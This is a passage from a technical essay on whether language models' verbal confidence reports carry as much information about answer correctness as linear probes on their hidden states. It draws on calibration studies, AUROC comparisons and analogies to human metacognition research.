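3. In the two-stage model, the second error leaves the distance between the group averages unchanged, so the spread within each group must have grown by a factor of 1.47/0.91 = 1.61.
4. The added noise is therefore √(1.61² − 1) = 1.26 times the probe's spread within each group.

A modest difference in AUROC thus implies a second error larger than all the noise already in the probe's scores. A constant bias doesn't affect this calculation because it shifts every score by the same amount.

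Within this statistical model, the margin would grow by a factor of at least 1.61. The exact factor depends on how much of the spread within a group is error and how much comes from real differences between questions. The language model almost always gets some questions right and gets others right only by luck, so even a perfect measure of its success rate would give those correct answers different scores. If the whole spread were error, the margin would grow from 1.65 to 2.65 spreads. If error made up only half of the initial variance, the margin would more than double, from 1.16 to 2.38 spreads. We can't determine the true factor from AUROC alone.

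We can also estimate the noise from how well replies to differently worded requests agree. If two reports equal x plus independent errors of the same size, their correlation is the variance of x divided by the total variance of either report. Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.126 between the 0-to-100 format and a choice among five verbal labels. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, the added noise would have a spread 2.6 times that of x. This estimate is probably too high, because the crowding of replies above 90 also lowers the correlation. The correlation between the 0-to-100 format and a choice to answer or pass was −0.069. Adding independent noise to a shared x can't produce a negative correlation, so the two-stage model is at best incomplete for these reports.

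### Where the conversion fails

The groups have unequal spreads. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran three models with seven or eight billion parameters on 8,000 trivia and search questions at seven sampling temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Sampling temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

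To compare the spreads, Cacioli plotted the rate at which correct answers pass each cut-off against the rate for incorrect answers, after converting both to normal-distribution units. If the distributions are normal, the points lie on a line whose slope is the spread among incorrect answers divided by the spread among correct ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. At a temperature of 1 on the trivia questions, it was 0.63 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which would make the correct answers' scores about 1.6 times as spread out as the incorrect ones'. Cacioli attributes the difference to correct answers ranging from firmly known to barely known, while wrong guesses cluster in between.

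If unequal spreads were the only problem, we could replace d′ with dₐ, which divides the distance between the group averages by the root mean square of the two spreads, and AUROC would still equal Φ(dₐ/√2). But Cacioli's figures don't fit this equation either. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AUROC of 0.773 implies a dₐ of 1.06, while the fitted value is 1.39. For Mistral-7B the two figures are 0.80 and 1.97, though Cacioli warns that sparse bins inflate the second. Only the Llama-3 model without instruction training comes close, with 1.38 and 1.45. Even there, a direct fit gave a ratio of spreads of 1.17 while the slope gave 0.78, so the two methods give opposite answers about which group is more spread out. This is probably because the distributions aren't normal. An estimate such as 1.26 is therefore a rough guide at best, especially for instruction-trained models.

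Temperature can also distort the comparison. For the Llama-3 model without instruction training, AUROC rose from 0.751 at a temperature of 0.1 to 0.857 at 2.0, while accuracy on the same questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. If we mistook these two AUROCs for the scores of a report and a probe, the formula would give an added noise of 1.22, nearly as much as in the example, although no report was involved. The mix of questions can also distort the result. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* shows that people's confidence seems more informative when researchers analyse easy and hard trials together. We can learn about the report by comparing AUROCs only if both signals score the same answers to the same questions.

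The report may also not be a copy of x. In Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the weights that predict accuracy from a hidden state are orthogonal to the weights that predict stated confidence. This suggests that the model computes the two separately, but it doesn't prove that they are unrelated, since orthogonal sets of weights can give correlated totals when the numbers in the hidden state rise and fall together. If the report tracks x only weakly, v measures how unrelated the report and x are, rather than how much noise was added to a copy of x.

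### Why a report can still beat a probe

There is a limit on how good a report can be. Let C be whether the answer is correct and h the whole internal state from which the model produces its report. If the report depends on C only through h, the data processing inequality holds:

I(C; r) ≤ I(C; h)

Here, I denotes mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds because anyone with h and the model's weights could run the rest of the network and generate the report. The best possible reader of h can therefore always match the report's margin by reproducing the report.

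A linear probe is not the best possible way to read a model's activations, and it usually reads only one layer at one token position. When the model is asked for its confidence, it can draw on all the earlier tokens at every layer.

The inequality is also weaker than it looks. The text of the question and answer determines every hidden state, so it carries at least as much information about correctness as the hidden states do. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) gives the example of an encrypted text, which keeps all its information but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a reader with limited computing power can extract. Computation can create this usable information, although it can't increase ordinary mutual information.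 A linear probe can therefore extract more from a later layer than from an earlier one, even though the later layer contains no new information.

A linear probe can completely miss information that a hidden state contains. Suppose two numbers in the state are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the answer is correct exactly when the two numbers match. Any linear probe on these numbers has an AUROC of 0.5. But a later layer that multiplies them separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly, so a report based on that layer could be perfect.

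Researchers have found little sign that this happens on a large scale. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small neural networks, which can pick up such patterns, did no better as probes than linear ones. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a nonlinear probe had the lowest calibration error of six signals before rescaling. After rescaling, the linear probe had a better Brier score than the nonlinear one, 0.184 against 0.196 (the score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better). The best signal computed from the model's output nearly matched the linear probe, at 0.187. Still, a small network trained on a few thousand answers may miss information that the model's remaining layers can use.

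Timing probably matters more. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compares probes on hidden states from before and after the model works out its answer, and the later probes have lower calibration error through most of the network. A probe that reads the state before the answer is therefore at a disadvantage against a report that comes after it. Even so, the best probes outperformed the verbal reports in all three of the study's domains. A report can in principle need a smaller margin than a linear probe, but none of these experiments provides an example.

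### The same second stage in human confidence research

Psychologists face a similar problem when people rate their own decisions. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a striped patch for a tenth of a second, decides whether it tilts left or right, and then rates their confidence. The decision has its own d′, which measures how well the participant can tell left from right.

One drawback of scoring the ratings by AUROC is that the score depends on how hard the task is. *How to measure metacognition* points out that if a participant is purely guessing, the right answers are flukes, and introspection could not tell them from the wrong ones. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on real data and found that AUROC rises steeply as the task gets easier.

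Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed relation between confidence and correctness. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A participant with a d′ of 1.5 and a meta-d′ of 1.2 has an M-ratio of 0.8, which means some of the information behind the decisions didn't reach the confidence ratings.

Metacognitive noise affects the rating but not the decision, so it corresponds to e₂. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* shows in simulations that increasing this noise makes confidence less informative without changing the accuracy of decisions. Guggenmos (2022), in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, separates noise that enters when a person reads out the evidence from noise that enters when they put their confidence on a scale. In the paper's simulations, the M-ratio still varied with task performance, while the estimated noise was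 largely independent of it. In real data, the estimated noise has less of an advantage, because Rahnev found that both measures fall slightly as tasks get easier.

The rating also does not always lose information. *Metacognition across sensory modalities* reports several participants with M-ratios above 1 in tasks with images, warmth and pain. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, models how this could happen by assuming that the part of the mind that rates a decision receives a noisy copy of the original evidence and a second, independent piece of evidence. When the second piece had a quarter of the original's error, the M-ratio was 4.5. A language model might gain information in the same way if it checks its answer again before it states a confidence. The equation r = x + b + e₂ with independent errors leaves out this possibility.

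Meta-d′ requires a decision between two options and a separate confidence rating. A language model answering an open question makes no such decision, so researchers have to use correctness instead. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) argues that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the M-ratio close to 1. The small remaining differences mostly reflect the unequal spreads that Cacioli measured, since the M-ratio and the slope had a rank correlation of 0.95 across models. An M-ratio near 1 on open questions is therefore not evidence that a report adds little noise.

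A simpler measure from the same tradition works for open questions. The researcher also asks the model whether it knows the answer to each question, then compares how often it says yes when its answer is right with how often it says yes when its answer is wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) calls this measure type-2 d′. If a model is right 90% of the time and always says yes, its reports are correct for 90% of questions, but its type-2 d′ is zero. It would claim to know the answer to every question it can't answer, however far below the boundary the question lies.

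## What comparisons on the same questions find

The noise calculation above used AUROCs of 0.85 for a probe and 0.74 for a report, both measured for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA. They come from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well various signals ranked right answers above wrong ones when four open models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions from ten datasets in free text. The 0.74 comes from the true-or-false question, the hybrid of verbal report and token probability, rather than from a confidence that the model stated.

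The size of the gap depends on details of both methods. An answer often sits in the middle of a longer reply, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Orgad and colleagues got 0.85 by probing the last token of the answer itself, here "Hartford", and 0.71 by probing the last token of the whole reply. The true-or-false question scored 0.66 in its plain version and 0.74 in a version that focused on the exact answer. Depending on these choices, the result could have ranged from a 0.19 lead for the probe to a 0.03 lead for the true-or-false question.

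On some other tasks the gap was much wider. On Winobias, a set of sentences where the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.92, while the true-or-false question scored between 0.40 and 0.45, which is worse than chance. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, the probe scored 0.95 and the true-or-false question about 0.6. But predicting correctness from the lowest token score within the answer, which comes from the model's output, scored 0.89. The output therefore contained most of the information about correctness, which was missing only from the model's judgement of its own answer.

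A probe trained on one dataset rarely beat token scores on another unless both datasets required similar skills, such as recalling facts.

### Ranking answers to the same question

A signal can do well on such tests just by picking out the hard questions. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoided this by comparing answers to the same question. They took three open models and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was not among them. They then scored each signal on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, much as AUROC does, but only paired answers to the same question.

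One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. The candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B included two correct ones, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four incorrect ones, making eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Token probability ranked three pairs correctly, the true-or-false question five, and the probe all eight. But the probe gave the two correct answers scores of 46.5% and 8.0%, so someone who accepted only answers above 50% would have rejected both.

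On average, the probe ranked 40% more pairs correctly than the best signal from the output, which was always the true-or-false question. The lead was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that hidden states carry factual information that the output doesn't express. It is weaker evidence about verbal reports. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models for stated scores on several scales, but left these scores out of the main comparison because they performed poorly.

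### Predictions before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared probes with stated confidence before the model had produced any answer. They asked six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to rate from 0 to 100% how likely they were to answer each question correctly. Separately, they probed the hidden state h at the last token of the question.

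Their probe is simpler than the usual linear probe. It takes the average hidden state over questions that the model goes on to answer correctly, m₁, and the average over those it gets wrong, m₀. The weights are the difference between the two, w = m₁ − m₀, and the score is

score = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

where m is the point halfway between the averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A positive score means that the hidden state lies on the "correct" side of the halfway point. The score isn't a probability, so this study provides AUROC but no calibration error.

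The researchers computed w from TriviaQA questions and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs are:

| Questions | Probe | Verbal report |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.54 |

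The probe did better in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. Two of the three exceptions were on the word problems, where neither signal was much better than chance. The probe does predict success on simple sums, so it probably fails on word problems because they take several steps of reasoning that the model hasn't yet carried out.

In the third exception, a report clearly beat a linear probe. On simple arithmetic, the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.913, against 0.835 for the probe. The probe read layer 76, which had worked best on trivia. Switching to layer 32, chosen for arithmetic, raised its AUROC to 0.979. So the hidden states contained the information, but a researcher would need graded arithmetic questions to find the right layer, while a user can ask the model for its confidence without them.

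Some of the reports barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of the stated confidence was between 0.499 and 0.502 on four of the six datasets, about what we would get if the model gave the same number every time. This model was not trained to follow instructions, so it may not have carried out the request. But Ministral 8B, which was, did little better. Such results inflate the average gap between probes and reports, but show little about how reports relate to the hidden state in models that can do the task.

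The models sometimes answered "I don't know" although the prompt called for an answer. Probe scores were even lower for these questions than for those the models answered incorrectly. A model's unprompted "I don't know" can therefore be consistent with the probe score even if the confidence percentages it states track correctness only weakly.

A probe's ranking can transfer to new questions even when its cut-off does not. On the city questions, the probe for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy was 50% with a cut-off fitted to trivia. A probe and cut-off fitted to city questions reached 77%. Probes, like verbal reports, can therefore have a bias that changes with the topic, and anyone who uses a probe on new questions has to allow for that bias in the margin for error.

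### Reports after the answer

A model has more information on which to base its confidence once it has answered. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* asked five open models with up to 32 billion parameters for their confidence before and after answering. The second request told the model that it had already answered the problem and asked for the probability that the answer was correct, in the form "Confidence: X%". The probe read the model's state at the last token of this request. The study closely matches the two-stage model because the language model then produced its report from that state.

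The nine datasets covered factual recall, logic and mathematics. For each model and dataset, the researchers used 60% of the questions to develop the probes and the other 40% to test them. They trained probes at every eighth layer and picked the layer with the best calibration on a held-out part of the 60%. The table shows how much better the chosen probes did than the verbal self-reports.

| Domain | AUROC gain before answering | AUROC gain after | ECE reduction before | ECE reduction after |
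|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Logic | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Verbal reports were better in every domain after the models answered the questions, but so were the probes. The gap in AUROC therefore hardly narrowed on factual questions, and it widened on mathematics and logic. The reports' AUROC after answering averaged only 0.66 on factual questions, 0.62 on mathematics and 0.59 on logic.

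The probes' advantage over self-reports was smallest in mathematics. For Qwen3-7B, the report made after answering had an ECE of 0.37, and the best probe layer had 0.36. Mistral-Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.22 for the report and 0.18 for the best layer.

The way questions were sampled may partly explain the calibration gaps in this study. The sampling kept both right and wrong answers to at most 65% of each set. A model that is right 85% of the time and reports 85% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but if right answers are discarded at random until they make up 65% of the remaining set, the ECE of the same reports rises to 0.20. A probe trained on the reduced set would learn the new proportion and avoid this error. The sampling doesn't create the AUROC gains in this way, since discarding right answers at random doesn't change how the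 remaining ones compare with the wrong ones.

### A forecasting model with a biased report

In most of these comparisons, the probe ranks answers better than the report does. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found an exception in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained to forecast news events. Each prompt contains a question, such as where a court hearing will take place, and usually summaries of about five news articles. It includes instructions to reason, answer in a few words and state the probability that the answer is right. It also includes a statement that a Brier rule will determine the model's reward, so confident mistakes will reduce the reward more than cautious ones.

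The researchers tested several kinds of probe, all of which combine hidden states from many tokens. The simplest averages them. Another takes a weighted average, with weights that the probe learns. The one they chose, a covariance probe, works as follows:

1. For each token, it computes two lists of 64 weighted sums from the hidden state.
2. It multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second, which gives 4,096 products.
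3. It averages each product over all the tokens.
4. It takes a weighted sum of the 4,096 averages and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function.

The products let the probe pick up features that tend to occur together, which an ordinary linear probe can't do. The probe read layer 21 of 36 and covered the text from the start of the prompt to the end of the model's reasoning.

On 302 questions with ten attempts each, the probe and the stated probability had nearly equal AUROCs (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe had a lower ECE (0.044, compared with 0.093). The stated probabilities were close to calibrated below 0.5 and overconfident above it. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.75 were right 44% of the time, and those at about 0.93 were right 70% of the time.

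A user can correct much of this without access to hidden states. Suppose she wants to act only on forecasts that are more likely to be right than wrong. If the share of correct forecasts rises evenly between those two points, it passes 50% at a stated probability of about 0.79, so she can set her cut-off there instead of at 0.5. There is no sign in these figures that she would then need a wider margin than someone with the probe.

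Two signals with equal AUROCs can make different mistakes, but another experiment suggests that these two are closely related. Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from the prompt, or added a misleading one, and recorded how the stated probability and the output of a similar probe changed. Across 1,792 cases, the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and the sizes of their changes had a rank correlation of 0.57. The written reasoning was a poorer guide to changes in the stated probability. In 23% of the removals that clearly shifted that probability, the reasoning changed no more than it would from random variation.

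Both readings also seem to depend more on the prompt than on the reasoning. Probes that read only as far as the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. When the researchers made a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster skip its reasoning and answer at once, its stated confidence on each question stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between answers with and without reasoning.

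The probe and the stated probability may no longer perform equally well on unfamiliar questions. On a set from the broadcaster Al Jazeera, the AUROC of the stated probability fell to 0.587. The probe was still better calibrated there, with an ECE of 0.140 against 0.178 for the stated probability. Both were worse calibrated than on a set about sport, where the ECE was 0.064 for the probe and 0.089 for the stated probability.

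### Two models without forecasting training

The researchers repeated the comparison with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, on 2,960 test attempts each. They trained only the probes, not the models. With these models, the probes did better on both measures.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Report AUROC | Probe ECE | Report ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
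| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probes for the GLM models were supposed to read the reasoning before the model gave its answer, but GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted the answer in its reasoning. After the researchers removed attempts that contained a draft answer or lacked a usable stated probability, only 423 were left, and the probe's lead in AUROC shrank from 0.099 to 0.055. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller lead runs from −0.006 to 0.111, which includes both zero and the lead on the full test. It isn't clear that the drafts gave the probe an unfair advantage, since the model also has its own answer in the text when it states its confidence.

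The result for GLM-4.5-Air is firmer. In some attempts, its reasoning stated the probability early. Excluding those left 1,747 attempts, on which the probe's lead was 0.110 (interval 0.069 to 0.149). On the full test, the lead corresponds to added noise of about 1.2 times the probe's own spread, using the earlier conversion from AUROC.

The three probes have similar AUROCs, between 0.756 and 0.783, so the models differ mostly in their reports. Training in forecasting may have taught Eternis-Forecaster to put more of its internal evidence into the number it states. This is only a guess, because the GLM models also received better-chosen articles and differ from the forecaster in many other ways. The cleanest test would be to run the same comparison on Qwen3-8B before and after the forecasting training.

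### A report trained for calibration

In mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues examined a model trained specifically to state its confidence accurately. They trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, which rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately so that learning to solve problems doesn't make the stated confidence less accurate. They then fitted a probe that read the last token before the model's final answer, using about 4,000 problems from a standard mathematics dataset. The test used 145 problems from the American competitions AMC and AIME, with four attempts at each.

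They also recalibrated the stated confidence by isotonic regression. This method uses graded answers to replace each stated value with the share of correct answers among those with similar stated confidence, without reversing the order of any two values. The recalibrated report had an ECE of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The difference is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero.

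The probe still ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929. The best of the other signals, the token probability of the whole response, reached 0.865. The model's stated confidence was also one of those signals, so its AUROC was at most 0.865, at least 0.064 below the probe's.

A verbal self-report can be better calibrated than a probe and still need a wider margin for error, because recalibration doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

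For Qwen3-8B without the DCPO training, the researchers compared the probe only with token probabilities. The probe did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.752 and an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270. The comparison didn't include verbal reports, so it can't show how much the training improved them.

### Telling noise from bias

Because AUROC doesn't depend on calibration, it helps distinguish two kinds of error. If the probe and the report have the same AUROC but different ECE, as in Eternis-Forecaster, the report's disadvantage is a bias in the broad sense, and a fixed correction can remove it. If the report has the lower AUROC, it has either picked up noise or lost information, and no rescaling that preserves the order of its scores can close the gap.

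By this test, the reports of GLM-4.5-Air and of the five models in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* have both bias and added noise. GLM-4.7-Flash's report has a large bias and perhaps some added noise. The DCPO model's report had little bias left after recalibration, but it still ranked answers less well.

Randomness in the choice of words doesn't explain all of the lower AUROCs. The study of five models had them always choose the most probable next token, so asking the same question again would have produced the same report. Its gaps of 0.07 to 0.15 must have a more systematic cause. The report might not reflect part of what the probe detects, or it might depend on something irrelevant, such as how fluent the answer is. Biases that vary between topics would also lower the AUROC, because they change how answers on one topic rank against answers on another. Part of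 the gap could also arise because the probe, unlike the report, is trained on graded answers.

Rescaling can remove much of a probe's apparent lead. A common method, Platt scaling, replaces a score s with σ(a·s + c) and fits a and c to graded answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the probes lost their lead in ECE after Platt scaling, and the signals from the model's output then generally did better. Only the linear probe's narrow lead in Brier score remained.

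*Cognitive Dissonance*, an early study by Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), reached a similar conclusion. It compared probes with the token probabilities of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on questions with two possible answers. The probes were more accurate on all three datasets, by less than one percentage point on one and more than 20 on another. The researchers attributed much of this advantage to the probes' better calibration on uncertain answers. They found few cases in which the probe was confidently right while the model was confidently wrong, except in one dataset, which contained a significant number.

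They also found that the output sometimes contains information that the probe misses. On a set of science questions, GPT-J's token probabilities picked the right answer 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two 90.5%. Averaging improved on the probe in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, which could not have happened if the output were only a noisy copy of what the probe reads. These results again come from token probabilities, but the same test would show whether verbal reports are noisy copies of the probe's evidence or partly independent of it.

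### What closed models leave out

All these comparisons use open models, because a probe needs access to hidden states. Outside researchers can usually get only text, and sometimes token probabilities, from closed models. Most of the open models compared have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and they are much weaker than the best models now in use.

Closed models' verbal reports may be considerably better. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which only verbal reports were available. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported its confidence after answering factual questions, its ECE was 0.08, compared with averages of 0.27 for the five open models' reports and 0.10 for their probes. In mathematics, AUROC was 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.75 for GPT-5.4, compared with averages of 0.62 for the open models' reports and 0.67 for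 their probes. GPT-5.4 was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.32 in mathematics.

These scores are for different answers by different models, so they don't show that a closed model's report is as good as a probe on the same model. A probe might also work better on a stronger model's hidden states. But the gaps measured in small open models are a poor basis for estimating the added margin in a closed one.

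## Whether the two readings differ most near the boundary

A lower AUROC for verbal reports doesn't show where their extra errors occur. They could be on borderline questions, where a wider margin would remove them, or on questions the model never gets right. Borderline questions can be a small part of a test. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the small open model Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. It was right all ten times on 963 and wrong all ten times on 729, which leaves 308, or 15.4%, in between.

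On another 1,000 trivia questions, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.805 for a probe. If these questions have the same mix, and the model gets the in-between ones right half the time, 71% of the pairs used to calculate each AUROC contain one question that the model always gets right and one that it always gets wrong. Only about 2% contain two in-between questions. Much of the probe's lead must therefore come from questions far from the boundary. The model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions, including at least 405 of the 428 it got wrong.

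The average result can also improve without any improvement on borderline questions. The same study trained the model to state a confidence that matched its share of right answers in ten attempts, and the AUROC of the stated confidence rose to 0.774. But the trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. On questions it got right four to seven times out of ten, the AUROC fell by 0.233, though there were few such questions.

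### Fitting a curve to each reading

To find out where the errors are, we would sort the questions by success rate:

1. We measure each question's success rate from many attempts.
2. For each question we take a probe reading and a verbal report, both before the model answers, and use a cut-off to turn each into a verdict of "knows" or "doesn't know".
3. At each success rate, we plot the share of questions with the verdict "knows", separately for the probe and the report.
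4. We fit an S-shaped curve to each set of points.

If the errors are normally distributed, the curve is

share of "knows" = Φ((s − m) / w)

where s is the success rate, m is the midpoint and w is the width. The midpoint is the success rate at which half the verdicts are "knows". If it isn't 50%, the reading has a bias. The width is the standard deviation of the reading's error, and the margin for error is proportional to it. A perfect reading would have a midpoint of 50% and no width, so its curve would jump from 0 to 100% at the boundary.

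In this invented example, a probe has a midpoint of 50% and a width of 10 points, while a report has a midpoint of 35% and a width of 20 points. The last column shows the report after we raise the stated confidence required for "knows", which moves its midpoint to 50%.

| Success rate | Probe: "knows" | Report: "knows" | Report, cut-off moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 11% | 2% |
| 20% | 0% | 23% | 7% |
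| 30% | 2% | 40% | 16% |
| 40% | 16% | 60% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 50% |
| 60% | 84% | 89% | 69% |
| 70% | 98% | 96% | 84% |
| 80% | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The probe reaches 95% correct verdicts 16.5 points from the boundary on either side. The report, before we move its cut-off, reaches 95% at a success rate of 68%, which is 18 points above the boundary. On questions that the model usually gets right, the report therefore looks nearly as good as the probe. Below the boundary, the report is reliable only at success rates under about 2%, a margin of 48 points. After we move the cut-off, the report's margin is 33 points on both sides, 16.5 points more than the probe's.

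Even in this simple case, with the cut-off moved, the probe's advantage peaks about 14 points from the boundary, where 91% of its verdicts are right, compared with 75% of the report's. The difference is smaller at a success rate of 50%, where both split their verdicts evenly, and at 90%, where both are nearly always right. If the report only adds noise, we should therefore look for the largest difference on either side of the boundary, not exactly on it.

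Kumaran and colleagues fitted such curves to a model's choices, though not to its confidence. When Qwen 2.5 7B compared the sizes of two circles, the midpoint was at 0.080 on their scale of size difference instead of at zero. The fitted curve predicts that the model picks the lower circle 12.5% of the time when the circles are the same size. If the curve is logistic, these two figures imply that the size difference must favor the lower circle by about 0.20 before the model picks it 95% of the time, but must favor the upper circle by only about 0.04. A researcher who tested only one direction would badly misjudge the model's precision.

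If a report never varies, its curve is a flat line, with no useful midpoint or width.

Sampling error in the measured success rates also distorts the curves. With ten attempts at a question whose true rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 16 points. If the questions are spread evenly, this error widens the probe's curve from 10 points to about 19 and the report's from 20 to about 26. The apparent added margin then drops from 16.5 points to about 11, so too few attempts make the report look closer to the probe than it is. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to graded success rates, using 50 attempts per problem for small models and 5 for a larger one. At a true rate of 50%, those counts give standard deviations of 7 and 22 points, respectively.

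Borderline questions are also scarce. Gemma's 308 in-between questions average about 34 for each score from one to nine out of ten. With 34 questions, the measured share of "knows" verdicts can easily be off by 17 percentage points, so researchers would have to search for more borderline questions.

### Why one attempt is the wrong standard

Running each question once and checking whether "knows" goes with a right answer fails near the boundary, though it would take much less compute than running each question repeatedly. If a model gets a question right half the time, nobody who sees only the question and the model's state before it answers can predict a single randomly sampled attempt better than a coin toss. A reading that correctly puts the success rate at 50% would therefore look no better than chance on this test.

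Let q be the share of "knows" verdicts at a success rate s. The chance that a verdict matches the outcome of one attempt is

q·s + (1 − q)·(1 − s)

At s = 50%, the score against single attempts is 50% for any value of q. At s = 60%, the probe in the example gives the right verdict for 84% of questions and the corrected report does so for 69%. Their scores against single attempts are 57% and 54%. The difference shrinks from 15 points to 3 because scoring against single attempts multiplies it by 2s − 1, which is 0.2 here.

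Scoring readings against single attempts also gives the wrong margins. Even a perfect reading can't match single attempts 95% of the time until the success rate reaches 95%. The probe would then need a margin of 45 points and the report 46, so the added margin would almost disappear. Readings taken before the answer must therefore be scored against success rates.

A good score across many questions doesn't remove the problem. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps. The agent tried two programming tasks ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scored every attempt by its task's failure rate would have an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, but exactly 0.5 among attempts at the same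 task, because they would all have the same score.

Probes that read an early hidden state seem to work largely this way. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a published type of probe that reads the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 across mathematics problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed two open models after one to ten steps of work on programming tasks and found average within-task AUROCs of 0.513 and 0.509. For one of the models, their data rule out a value of about 0.554 or more.

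These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to stop a failing attempt early, but they don't count against using a probe to estimate a success rate, which is a property of the question and the model rather than of a single attempt.

Once an attempt is under way, a model's hidden states can carry information about how it will end. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe read the hidden states 48 tokens into the reasoning. Among attempts that had not yet stated an answer, it predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. Some of the signal remained when the comparison was between two answers to the same question. A fair comparison of probes and self-reports therefore takes both readings at the same moment, because a probe that reads after the model has begun can predict the result better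 than a report made beforehand without being any better at estimating success rates.

### Disagreements between probes and outputs

It takes less work to look at the cases where the two readings disagree. Liu and colleagues did this in 2023 when they compared probes with the token probabilities of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They named three kinds of disagreement: confabulation, where one reading has low confidence; deception, where the two readings contradict each other with high confidence; and heterogeneity, where each reading does better on different inputs. Most disagreements involved a low-confidence reading, and only CREAK, a dataset of short claims that take some common sense to judge, had a significant number of high-confidence contradictions.

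We would expect this pattern if the readings differ by modest errors, but "unsure" here describes the reading's own score, not the question's success rate. In the fridge example, this would mean sorting cases by the displayed temperature. Disagreements also cluster near a cut-off because scores of 48% and 52% lead to opposite verdicts, while scores of 55% and 90% lead to the same one. Verdicts would therefore differ mostly on unsure cases even if the gap between the scores were equally large everywhere.

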